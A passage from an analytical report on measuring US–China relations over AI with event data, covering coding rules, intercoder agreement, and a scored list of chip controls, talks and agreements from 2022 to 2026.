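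CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, is the nearest precedent for the chip controls. From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies used it to agree on which goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, and computers were on its lists. An event dataset would include the start of the controls and perhaps the major revisions, but not the thousands of sales the controls prevented. When the members shortened the lists in 1954, a coder could have recorded the change as cooperation, although a strict embargo on military technology remained.

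Washington has introduced its chip controls in a series of announcements since October 2022, and each can enter the data as a new hostile act. A count of events would therefore make the technology conflict look fiercer today than in 1965, even though the Soviet Union could legally buy far less from the West then than China can now. The alignment score has a milder form of the same defect, because a restriction loses 30 percent of its weight each year even while it remains in force.

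Fan's data for 1980 show separate American and Soviet clusters of states, whereas in 2024 most countries had positive relations with both Washington and Beijing. A US–China score does not include those countries' decisions on whether to follow American controls, and these decisions matter more when so many countries deal with both sides.

The sanctions of 1980 are easier to code. In January 1980 President Carter responded to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan by suspending licences for high-technology exports, along with most grain sales and Soviet fishing rights in American waters. The suspension was openly meant to punish, so it fits CAMEO's definition of an embargo, which carries −8.0 in Schrodt's weights. CoCom's standing controls fit less well because governments presented them, like the chip controls, as a security measure. A strict coder could give Carter's temporary suspension −8.0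 and a permanent set of controls −4.0. President Reagan lifted the grain embargo in April 1981 but kept the technology restrictions, which suggests that they were more than a temporary gesture.

None of the original hand-coded datasets covers all four precedents. COPDAB and WEIS both end before the 1980 sanctions, and WEIS begins after the hotline agreement. An analyst who wants a Cold War series for technology has to compile it from official documents, just as they would for AI.

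### Rules for a fair comparison

1. Use one dataset for both periods, and compare similar phases. Whole periods, such as 1979–1985 and 2018–2024, are safer than single years. If an analyst does choose single years, the best and worst of each period should both appear.

2. Judge each score by what was normal at the time. Across pairs that include a major nation, the average act scored 3.28 in the 1970s, with a standard deviation of 4.62, and 3.73 in the 2020s, with a standard deviation of 3.88. The US–Russian average for 2022 is 2.0 standard deviations below the norm of the 2020s, but it would have been only 1.6 below that of the 1970s.

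3. Report the averages of hostile and friendly acts separately, with the number of each. Otherwise a loss of agreements looks the same as an increase in threats.

4. Apply the rules on third countries to both periods. If American arms for Taiwan count as hostile acts toward Beijing, Soviet arms for Hanoi have to count as hostile acts toward Washington. The same goes for summits: either every document counts in both periods, or each summit counts once.

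5. Keep a yearly list of technology restrictions in force, alongside the series of new acts. For CoCom and the chip controls, the list could give the categories of goods that need a licence and the share of trade they cover.

6. Measure danger separately, with nuclear alerts, military encounters and shots fired. The Correlates of War levels are a starting point up to 2014, but the analyst should list nuclear alerts individually, because that scale ranks them below the seizure of a boat.

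## Separating technology and AI from the rest of the relationship

To measure hostility over AI, an analyst first has to pick out the acts that concern it, because CAMEO action codes do not record what an act is about. A negotiation has the same code whether the delegations discuss AI, fentanyl or soybeans. A score for the whole relationship hardly moves even when acts concerning AI become much more hostile, because there are few of them. If one act in twenty is about AI and those acts become four points more hostile on average, the overall mean falls by only 0.2 points. A naval incident unrelated to AI could lower the mean just as much.

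### Subject labels in existing datasets

PLOVER's context field is meant to record what an act is about, so it seems the obvious tool for identifying events about technology and AI. It had no entry for technology in 2017, but POLECAT now uses one. *Creating Custom Event Data Without Dictionaries* (Halterman, Schrodt and colleagues, 2023) gives test results for 25 contexts, including technology and cyber attacks but none specific to AI.

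The technology label is also one of the least accurate. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect result, is 0.744, compared with 0.862 for cyber attacks. The test used only 75 stories. The published figures imply that the software found 32 of the 43 technology stories and wrongly applied the label to 11 of the 32 others.

When a subject is rare, a false-alarm rate of one in three means that most labelled stories are about something else. Suppose 50 of 1,000 US–China stories concern technology. At the same error rates, the software would correctly label about 37 of them and mislabel about 327 others, so only about one in ten labelled stories would be about technology. The real share is probably higher, because the annotators mostly read stories that contained relevant keywords or were hard for the software to classify, which made the test harder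 than ordinary news. POLECAT also removes some labels with a keyword filter. Still, Schrodt said in 2023 that POLECAT as a whole produced too many false positives.

The label also applies to a whole story rather than to each act in it. Halterman and colleagues cite a report that Presidents Obama and Macron met to discuss Syria after a chemical attack there. The report yields two events, a meeting and an attack, and any context label applies to both. Similarly, a report on trade talks that is mostly about chips could attach "technology" to a dispute over soybeans. The label can help analysts find stories worth reading, but they should not use it to count acts.

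GDELT's themes have the same defect. They come from a companion file, the Global Knowledge Graph, which tags whole articles. Pang's US–China extract sorts GDELT events by direction and by whether they are verbal or material, but not by subject.

GDELT Cloud does better in one respect, because its technology codes describe the event itself. Code TE05, for strategic technology control, covers export controls, the blacklisting of technology companies and bans on joint research once a government has enacted them. But the technology domain has no code for talks or agreements, because GDELT Cloud puts diplomatic acts in its political domain. A technology filter would therefore keep the chip controls and drop the Geneva talks, and the resulting series would show only hostility even if the two governments also cooperated.

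Technology events have a magnitude from 0 to 10 instead of a conflict–cooperation score, so the number doesn't distinguish friendly acts from hostile ones. GDELT Cloud's *Event Coding* reports a test in which the service coded the same 59 events three times, and it advises users to ignore magnitude differences smaller than 0.72 between single events. The consistently coded record is also only a few months long, according to GDELT Cloud's *Methodology*. When the company replaced its coding software, the old and new versions differed by more than 25 percent on about two thirds of its country series. An analyst could use these codes to watch for new controls, but not to compare 2026 with 2022.

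### Searching by keyword

Where a dataset includes a description of each event, an analyst can search the text. This takes little effort, but it can return unrelated events and miss relevant ones. A search for "AI" that ignores capitalization would find American protests over the detention of the artist Ai Weiwei in 2011. It would miss a rule on "advanced computing items" if the description did not mention what the items were for.

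Rogers and colleagues show a careful way to build a list of terms. For their index of US–China tension, six research assistants read about 4,000 newspaper articles and identified more than 900 that discussed rising tension. Three algorithms then suggested words typical of those articles, and the researchers chose among them, leaving out words that produced false matches, such as "virus" and the surnames of Chinese leaders.

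Their tests also show that a filter can remove events it should keep. One version of the index excluded articles containing "sport", "game" or "Olympic". It correlates with the original at 0.90, but in August 2008 and February 2022, the months of the two Beijing Olympics, the original jumped and the filtered one fell. This happened because the exclusions also removed articles about protests and the American diplomatic boycott. AI-specific events are so few that losing two or three could change the result, so a keyword list for AI should be broad, and people should reject the false matches by hand.

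### What has already been published

No published series of US–China acts about AI, or about technology generally, appears to cover both cooperation and conflict in both directions, though several measures come close.

The tension index of Rogers and colleagues gives the monthly share of articles in seven American newspapers that mention both countries, a contentious issue and a sign of tension. It runs from January 1993 to September 2023, before the Geneva talks. The articles fall into three topics (economics, security and ideology), and technology could come under any of them. The index rose in December 2018 after the arrest of a Huawei executive, but it barely changes when Rogers and colleagues drop the terms for contentious issues. It tracks overall tension, and those terms do little to separate one dispute from another.

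Other measures track what people in one country say about the other. *The China Backlash* measures how often and how favourably American sources discuss China, using presidential and congressional records, newspapers, social media and think-tank reports. It finds that presidential sources have become less favourable since the early 2000s. Manoj's *New Dashboard* introduces a tracker of Chinese officials' statements on the United States since January 2021. The tracker classifies each statement by speaker, tone and topic, so it is a useful source of verbal acts on the Chinese side, but it does not cover American statements or what either government did.

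The Trade War Lab's China TIES dataset covers Chinese economic sanctions from 1949 to 2020 and includes written accounts of the cases. It ends before the first large American chip controls, so it does not cover Beijing's response to them.

Measures of decoupling track the links between the two countries' technology rather than the relations between their governments. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026) compares how readily patents in each country cite the other country's patents and their own. It finds that the two innovation systems have been steadily integrating since 2000, although political relations deteriorated sharply for part of that time. Engineers can go on building on a rival's work while their governments restrict trade. A patent measure could show whether chip controls separate the two countries' research, but it would be a poor guide to how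 hostile the governments are.

### The precedent of cyber conflict

Researchers on cyber conflict had the same problem a decade ago. *Automated Learning of Event Coding Dictionaries for Novel Domains* (Radford 2016) points out that the standard dataset of militarized disputes omitted Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Yet it included other disputes over Iran's nuclear programme that caused no physical damage. General event datasets covered cyber conflict little better, because many of their dictionaries lacked its actors and actions.

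Radford built CYLICON, a machine-coded dataset of cyber events. The method starts with short lists of seed phrases for actions, actors and issues. Software then finds other words that appear in similar contexts in cybersecurity news and adds them to the lists, which saves researchers most of the work of writing dictionaries. Radford checked how accurately the software coded each type of action and compared the results with ICEWS, with a dataset of armed conflicts and with UN crime statistics. Such comparisons can show whether the overall pattern is plausible, but not whether a particular record is right. A single wrong record could matter in a series of perhaps ten AI-specific acts a year.

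The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database is the better model for recording AI events because people make the final decision on each event. According to the *Cyber Events Database Codebook* (Harry, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), software collects candidate events from websites and, since 2025, from GDELT's news feed in more than 60 languages. After the software removes duplicates, a researcher decides whether each candidate was an unauthorised effort that had a discernible effect on its target. START, the centre behind the Global Terrorism Database, also uses software to narrow the pool of documents and experts to identify and code the events.

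An AI dataset could copy two of Maryland's fields directly. One gives the date of the event separately from the date of the report. The other marks whether researchers found the event with the old or new search method, so that users don't mistake a better search for a rise in attacks. But the codebook gives no figure for how often two researchers would reach the same decision, and that judgment is the hardest part of building an AI dataset.

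Maryland also takes the attacker's identity from the source without checking it. That would be risky in a dataset about two governments that accuse each other of theft. If Washington accuses Beijing of stealing an AI model, a coder can verify the accusation because it is public, but may not be able to verify the theft. The series should therefore include only the accusation unless Beijing admits responsibility.

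### Hard cases

When the US government restricts a Chinese AI developer, the direct target is a firm, but the restriction still counts as an act toward China if the government singles out the firm over its work on AI or cuts off its supply of AI chips. One announcement should count as one act, with the number of firms in a separate field. Otherwise, a list of 40 small companies would count for more than a ban on sales to the whole country.

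In August 2024 the Commerce Department added 42 Chinese companies to the Entity List, mostly for supporting Russia's military, for example by supplying American electronics. These are almost certainly the 42 companies in Fan and colleagues' list for that year. This act belongs outside the AI series because the stated reason for it was the war, and the chips in Russian drones and missiles are mostly ordinary ones. A search for "Entity List" would still pick it up. The analyst can keep such acts in a second list, so that anyone who prefers a broader definition can add them.

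China requires public generative AI services to meet its content rules. These rules help keep American chatbots out, but they are not an act toward the United States because they also apply to Chinese providers. A national law barring Chinese models from government computers would be an act toward China because it would single out Chinese products.

Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking US-China Decoupling in AI* (2025) describes two American reactions to the Chinese model DeepSeek that are borderline cases. One lawmaker proposed a bill to decouple American AI from China, and the University System of Georgia banned the app. Both were clearly about Chinese AI, but neither was an act of the national government. The bill would enter the series only if it became law.

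GDELT Cloud defines a technology control as a government act, yet its examples include the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC halting shipments to a customer after the US imposed controls. Counting both the US rule and TSMC's compliance would record one policy twice, so the coder should enter only the rule. The coder should also leave out a company's own decision to stop serving Chinese customers, even if officials welcome it.

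### An inclusion rule

An act belongs in the AI series if it meets all three conditions:

1. **Actor:** a national government body or official of the United States or China performed the act publicly and in an official capacity. A bill or a single legislator's speech does not qualify.
2. **Target:** the act addresses the other government, or it singles out the other country, its companies or its people.
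3. **Subject:** the official text names AI as a subject of the act, or the chips, chipmaking equipment or computing power used for AI.

Official threats and promises count as verbal acts. If a summit covers ten subjects, the coder records the part about AI as a separate act and leaves out the rest.

The third condition relies on what governments choose to write down. Washington's chip controls mention AI openly, while China's restrictions on gallium and germanium did not, although many observers saw them as a response to those controls. A series that applies this condition strictly would therefore make the United States look more hostile and China milder than they were. The best remedy is to publish a second, wider series that adds restrictions on chipmaking materials and any act that either government publicly linked to the chip dispute, and to report both sets of conclusions if they differ.

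### Two independent coders

Most of the disagreement in Fan's audit was over which events to include, so inclusion should be tested first. Halterman and colleagues had only one person label each article, for budgetary reasons, and acknowledge that this was not best practice. An AI series is small enough for two people to each read everything.

1. One person gathers candidates from official documents and a broad keyword search, in English and Chinese, and includes plenty of doubtful cases.
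2. Both coders practise on about 30 other cases. They revise the rule where it is unclear, and then stop changing it.
3. Each coder works alone, answers yes or no to each condition and copies the sentence that supports the answer. Both should read Chinese documents in the original, since *Measurement of event data from text* (2025) warns that machine coding of translated text is less accurate than expert coding of the original.
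4. The analyst calculates agreement before the coders discuss anything.
5. A third person settles the disagreements, and the analyst publishes the original decisions along with the final list.

Simple percentage agreement is misleading here because most candidates will fail the test. Suppose the coders judge 200 candidates as follows:

| | Second coder includes | Second coder excludes |
|---|---|---|
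| First coder includes | 30 | 12 |
| First coder excludes | 8 | 150 |

The two coders agree on 180 of 200 cases, or 90 percent. But a second coder who rejected every candidate without reading it would still have agreed with the first on 158 cases, or 79 percent.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement to expect if each coder had included the same share of cases at random:

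kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The first coder includes 21 percent of candidates and the second 19 percent. By chance, both would include a case 4 percent of the time (0.21 × 0.19) and both would exclude it 64 percent of the time (0.79 × 0.81), so they would agree by chance 68 percent of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers often ask for at least 0.7 or 0.8, but these thresholds are conventions.

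More worryingly, the table shows that the coders agreed on including only 30 of the 50 acts that either of them included. The analyst should calculate the yearly scores once with those 30 acts and once with all 50. If relations over AI worsen in one version and improve in the other, the rule is too vague to support a conclusion, even if kappa is acceptable.

The coders can then score the acts on the final list, again separately. The analyst should report the average difference between their scores as well as the correlation, because the scores would correlate perfectly even if one coder always scored two points lower than the other. Such a difference matters for any claim about how hostile a particular year was.

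## Placing AI-specific acts in the series, 2022 to 2026

Fan and colleagues print their full US–China list for 2024, so an analyst can calculate exactly how much AI-related acts would change that year's score. The table uses their codes, and its last column gives Schrodt's weights for the same types of act.

| US–China act, 2024 | Code | Model's score | Schrodt's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence chiefs meet in Singapore | 044 | +4.5 | +2.5 |
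| Talks on incidents at sea resume | 040 | +4.0 | +1.0 |
| Blinken visits China | 042 | +3.0 | +1.9 |
| US raises tariffs on Chinese goods | 163 | −6.5 | −8.0 |
| US sanctions firms supplying Russia's arms industry | 172 | −7.0 | −5.0 |
| US adds 42 Chinese companies to the Entity List | 172 | −7.0 | −5.0 |
| China holds exercises around Taiwan | 150 | −8.0 | −7.2 |
| Mean | | −2.43 | −2.83 |

The Biden administration announced those tariffs on 14 May 2024, the same day American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first government talks on AI. The model recorded the tariffs but missed the talks, as well as the presidents' meeting in Lima that November and their statement on nuclear weapons.

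### Coding the Geneva talks and the nuclear statement

Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation in Geneva, and a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese one. The governments published separate accounts and no joint statement. Washington said that the delegations compared their approaches to AI risk and that the Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said that its delegation backed the United Nations as the main forum for governing AI and objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. American officials had told reporters beforehand that those restrictions were not negotiable.

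That advance notice is a good reason not to use CAMEO's negotiation code, 046, which has a weight of +7.0. The delegations exchanged views but did not bargain. Code 044, a meeting in a third country, fits better and scores +2.5. The model used the same code for the defence chiefs' meeting in Singapore but raised the score to +4.5, presumably because they agreed to resume military communications. The Geneva talks produced no comparable agreement, so the ordinary weight is enough.

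A very literal coder could also enter each side's complaint as a separate act, at −2.0. The day's total would then be −1.5, so the first talks on AI would count as slightly hostile. It is better to enter only the meeting. Blinken's visit also covered Russia and trade frictions, but the model entered it as a single friendly act.

The statement of 16 November 2024 is shorter and harder to code. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments' published accounts include this point. The presidents also agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Neither president signed anything, and the accounts do not define human control or include a way for either side to check it.

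CAMEO has no code for a shared principle. "Express accord" has a weight of +3.4, an unspecified intent to cooperate +4.0 and a signed formal agreement +8.0. Intent to cooperate fits best, because the presidents made a commitment about future conduct but did not put it in a treaty. The formal agreement code would give one unsigned sentence the same weight as the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which set out rules for ships and aircraft.

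### How far two acts move the year

In the recalculation, the seven original acts keep their model scores, and the new restrictions get −7.0, the model's score for the Entity List additions.

| Version of 2024 | Acts | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published list | 7 | −17.0 | −2.43 |
| Add Geneva at +2.5 and the nuclear statement at +4.0 | 9 | −10.5 | −1.17 |
| Add them as a negotiation (+7.0) and a formal agreement (+8.0) | 9 | −2.0 | −0.22 |
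| Add them at +2.5 and +4.0, plus December's chip controls at −7.0 | 10 | −17.5 | −1.75 |
| Add October's rule on investment in Chinese AI as well, at −7.0 | 11 | −24.5 | −2.23 |

Including the Geneva and Lima meetings halves the year's measured hostility, and coding the same two acts more generously nearly eliminates it. The two codings differ by 0.95 points, even though the events coded are the same. For comparison, the average act across all pairs of countries scored 1.6 points higher in 1991–2009 than during the Cold War.

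The smoothed score is also sensitive to omitted acts. Suppose the alignment score stood at −0.40 before 2024, with the effective count of 23.3 used earlier. It would rise to −0.35 with the published list and to −0.30 with the two acts added. The difference is just over 0.05, the change that Fan and colleagues treat as a real shift in relations, so an omission by the model could look like a deterioration.

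The mean of −1.17 for 2024 adds only the missing talks, so it suggests a thaw that did not happen and should not be treated as a corrected score. The list also omits the American chip controls of December and the October rule on investment. Adding both brings the mean back to −2.23, or to −2.41 if the two restrictions get the embargo weight of −8.0, which is almost exactly the published figure. The model left out all acts about AI that year, but the cooperative and hostile ones roughly cancelled out, so the published figure is still a fair summary of 2024.

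An annual mean built on seven acts is enough to support a statement such as "relations were bad in 2024", but ranking 2024 against a year that scored −1.5 or −3.0 requires searching both years equally thoroughly for missing acts.

### The main acts from October 2022 to December 2026

The next table applies the inclusion rule for AI-specific acts to the whole period. Each announcement counts once, however many firms it names. A threat, a promise or an agreement to hold talks counts separately from any later act that carries it out. The table excludes routine remarks by spokespeople, because both governments make so many that they would swamp the other entries. The codes follow the September 2007 numbering, and the scores are Schrodt's weights for those types of act. Restrictions have the embargo weight of −8.0.

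| Date | Act | Direction | Code | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Oct 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | US → China | 163 | −8.0 |
| 12 Dec 2022 | Complaint to the World Trade Organization about the controls | China → US | 115 | −2.0 |
| 15 Dec 2022 | Entity List additions, including the AI chip designer Cambricon | US → China | 163 | −8.0 |
| 9 Aug 2023 | Order to prepare limits on investment in Chinese AI and chips | US → China | 131 | −5.8 |
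| 17 Oct 2023 | Tighter chip controls | US → China | 163 | −8.0 |
| 15 Nov 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to hold government talks on AI | Both | 036 | +4.0 |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva talks | Both | 044 | +2.5 |
| 28 Oct 2024 | Final rule on investment | US → China | 163 | −8.0 |
| 16 Nov 2024 | Statement on human control over nuclear use | Both | 030 | +4.0 |
| 2 Dec 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and equipment, with 140 Entity List additions | US → China | 163 | −8.0 |
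| 15 Jan 2025 | Entity List additions, including the AI developer Zhipu | US → China | 163 | −8.0 |
| 25 Mar 2025 | Entity List additions, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | US → China | 163 | −8.0 |
| 15 Apr 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | US → China | 163 | −8.0 |
| 13 May 2025 | Warning of penalties for using Huawei's Ascend AI chips | US → China | 131 | −5.8 |
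| 15 Jul 2025 | Promise to license H20 sales | US → China | 035 | +7.0 |
| 31 Jul 2025 | Regulator summons Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 | China → US | 090 | −2.0 |
| 8 Dec 2025 | Promise to allow sales of Nvidia's stronger H200 chip | US → China | 035 | +7.0 |
| 13 Jan 2026 | Rule opening H200 sales to case-by-case licences | US → China | 085 | +7.0 |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to hold government talks on AI | Both | 036 | +4.0 |
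| 8 Sep 2026 | Advisory accusing Chinese companies of distillation | US → China | 112 | −2.0 |
| Sep 2026 | AI talks during trade consultations | Both | 040 | +1.0 |
| 25 Sep 2026 | Agreement on an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Both | 036 | +4.0 |
| 15 Nov 2026 | Rule on remote access to AI chips | US → China | 163 | −8.0 |
| 19 Nov 2026 | Trump and Xi call for cooperation on AI in Shenzhen | Both | 022 | +3.4 |

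This list covers the 24 main acts and is not complete. A full search would probably find more Entity List additions, and adding one missed restriction to a four-act year like 2024 would lower that year's mean by about 1.1 points.

Some well-known acts do not meet the inclusion rule. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, which the Trump administration withdrew that May. It is excluded because it mostly set limits for countries other than China. Including both the Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal would raise the 2025 mean by about 0.5 points, because their scores nearly cancel and almost the same total would be divided by more acts. In 2024 the two governments supported each other's UN resolutions on AI, but they addressed the resolutions to the world rather than to each other.

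### Restrictions, easing and the rule of November 2026

In event data, permission to sell gets the same score whether or not anyone uses it, so the score may be a poor measure of trade. For the H200, Washington gets +7.0 for promising to allow the sales and another +7.0 for the rule that allowed them. Yet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had placed few orders, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

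The table also gives easing the same weight whether it undoes a restriction partly or completely. The H200, for example, was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, so the controls on better chips remained.

A keyword search for "AI" and "China" would miss the release announcing the remote-access rule. Chinese companies that cannot import a chip can rent time on it in a data centre abroad, and the Commerce Department wanted to close that route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces the rule without naming China, and it refers to AI as "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term.

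According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres need a licence for advanced chips if they provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the Commerce Department thinks buyers there may divert them.

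The rule belongs in the series, although a coder could object that it covers every arms-embargoed country and does not single out China. Bessent described it as part of restricting Chinese access, and ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports it in the same way. The licence requirements for the other five countries appear only indirectly in the US–China series. In a US–Malaysia series they would count as a hostile act, though Malaysia is not the country Washington is worried about.

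The date is also ambiguous. The department's release is dated 15 November, Morrison Foerster dates the filing to 16 November, and the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The choice of date doesn't affect an annual series, but in daily data it determines whether the rule comes four days before the summit or on the same day.

### Accusations and talks in September 2026

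On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An accusation has a weight of −2.0, even under the espionage subcategory, so a joint accusation by three agencies counts for no more than a complaint by one official. Fan and colleagues let their model score a diplomatic protest as low as −5.0. Using −5.0 for this accusation would lower the 2026 mean by 0.4 points.

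Less than two weeks later, the two governments discussed AI during trade consultations, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. AI was a side topic at these consultations, and a participant on the Chinese side told 玉渊谭天 (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*) that time had been very short, so the governments would take up specific issues in November. The right code is therefore an ordinary consultation, at +1.0.

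The formal announcement came with Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. The two governments published nearly identical sentences. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
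| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The incident channel | They agreed to establish it | They agree to establish it |

A coder who took the American text's "established" literally might enter a formal agreement at +8.0, because the word describes something finished. One who took the Chinese text's "agree on the establishment" literally would enter an intent to hold talks at +4.0, because the phrase leaves the establishment still to be done. Both texts call the November session the "next" exchange, which implies that the September talks were the first. The dialogue had therefore begun in practice, but it still had no published terms. The lower score is safer because both governments' statements support it.

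Both texts describe the incident channel as a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. If one government sends the other a warning, the act would count as sharing information, which scores +7.0, but the public might not hear of it for years, as with the 1963 hotline.

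The dialogue and the channel count as one act because they appear together as one of the eight items in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Counting them separately would raise the 2026 mean from +1.3 to +1.7. The same document includes a plan for an agreement on military crisis communication. That plan may matter more for preventing a war, but it belongs in the general series because its subject is not AI.

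A coder working from early reports could have missed the agreement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement. They wrote this on the day the visit ended, hours before the White House published its fact sheet. Their description is still correct in one sense, because nobody signed a separate document on AI. This is another reason not to use +8.0.

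After the May summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed that the presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Specialists consulted for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* considered the promise of the new channels uncertain. The agreement receives the code for an intent to meet (+4.0), as does the Biden–Xi agreement of November 2023.

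### Two accounts of Shenzhen

In November the accounts differed in substance. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement.

The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), contains no such agreement. In it, Xi calls on the two countries to communicate more about the security risks of AI and to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but he does not mention military decisions. The account also reports that Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

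Both governments published the commitment in 2024, so a coder could be confident that it existed. For Shenzhen, both accounts support only an appeal for cooperation, which scores +3.4. If Beijing later confirms Bessent's version, the score should rise to +4.0, the same as the nuclear statement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

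Generous coding would change the 2026 mean more than strict coding, but the mean stays positive either way. Scoring both the September announcement and the Shenzhen understanding as formal agreements would double it, from +1.3 to +2.6. Leaving out the Shenzhen understanding would lower it to +1.0.

The November round of the dialogue is not in the table. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that its purpose includes sharing methods for testing models. But the Chinese account of Shenzhen does not mention a session, and neither did Bessent in his remarks after returning. A coder should enter nothing until one of the governments confirms that the round took place. Adding it as an ordinary consultation would leave the yearly mean at +1.3. The presidents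 are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which could add an act before the year ends.

### China's countermeasures

Twelve of the 14 hostile acts in the table are American. The two Chinese ones, a trade complaint and a summons, both score −2.0. The imbalance is partly due to the inclusion rule, because Beijing has mostly answered chip controls with measures that do not name AI or do not single out the United States. The wider series, which adds restrictions on chipmaking materials and other acts tied to the chip dispute, includes eight more.

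| Date | Act | Direction | Code | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2023 | Ban on Micron's chips in critical infrastructure | China → US | 163 | −8.0 |
| 3 Jul 2023 | Export licences for gallium and germanium | China → US | 163 | −8.0 |
| 3 Dec 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | China → US | 163 | −8.0 |
| 9 Dec 2024 | Antitrust investigation of Nvidia | China → US | 090 | −2.0 |
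| 29 Sep 2025 | Entity List rules extended to affiliates of listed firms | US → China | 163 | −8.0 |
| 9 Oct 2025 | Wide export controls on rare earths | China → US | 163 | −8.0 |
| Nov 2025 | Suspension of the rare-earth controls | China → US | 085 | +7.0 |
| Nov 2025 | Suspension of the affiliates rule | US → China | 085 | +7.0 |

The December 2024 ban came a day after the American controls on memory chips. The rare-earth controls of October 2025 are the hardest to exclude from the main table, because they provided for case-by-case review of exports for advanced chips and for AI with military uses. They fail only the target condition, since they applied to buyers everywhere. The American remote-access rule also covers several countries, but it passes because of what officials said about it. An analyst who finds this treatment unequal could move both into the same series, which would lower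 the 2025 mean from −2.5 to −3.2.

In the wider series, seven of the 20 hostile acts are Chinese. Even this count probably understates China's share, because Chinese regulators sometimes give companies instructions without publishing them. In September 2025, for example, newspapers reported that regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. Neither series includes this instruction because it was not published, whereas an American ban has to be published as a rule.

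The White House described the deal that produced the two suspensions in more final terms than Beijing did, as it later did with the dialogue. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists a Chinese commitment to "effectively eliminate" current and proposed controls on rare earths, and to end retaliation against American chip makers. The Chinese commerce ministry said it would suspend the October measures for a year. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reports that Washington would delay the affiliates rule until 10 November 2026. Xinhua's list from September 2026 includes an extension of the outcomes of the talks that led to the deal. An extension keeps existing restrictions from returning but does not remove any new ones, so it does not earn another +7.0.

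### Yearly means beside the baseline

CAMEO has several plausible codes for a chip rule, so the table repeats the calculation with restrictions scored at −5.0 and −4.0. In both versions, the H200 rule of January 2026 scores +5.0, the weight for easing administrative sanctions. Threats and promises keep their original weights.

| Year | Hostile acts, mean | Friendly acts, mean | All acts | Restrictions at −5.0 | Restrictions at −4.0 | Wider series |
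|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, from October | 3 at −6.0 | None | −6.0 | −4.0 | −3.3 | −6.0 |
| 2023 | 2 at −6.9 | 1 at +4.0 | −3.3 | −2.3 | −1.9 | −5.2 |
| 2024 | 2 at −8.0 | 2 at +3.3 | −2.4 | −0.9 | −0.4 | −3.3 |
| 2025 | 5 at −6.4 | 2 at +7.0 | −2.5 | −1.3 | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| 2026, to 5 December | 2 at −5.0 | 5 at +3.9 | +1.3 | +1.5 | +1.6 | +1.3 |

All four versions of the series start at their lowest point in 2022 and end above zero in 2026. The year 2025 looks no better than 2024 in the main series but clearly better in the wider one, which includes the suspensions of November 2025. It is safest to say that acts about AI became less hostile over the four years, with no clear direction between 2024 and 2025.

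Starting the series in October 2022 exaggerates the improvement, because Washington introduced the first large chip controls that month, and any series that begins with its most hostile act is likely to improve afterwards. The mean for 2026 could also change easily. One more restriction that year would lower it to +0.2, and two more would lower it to −0.7.

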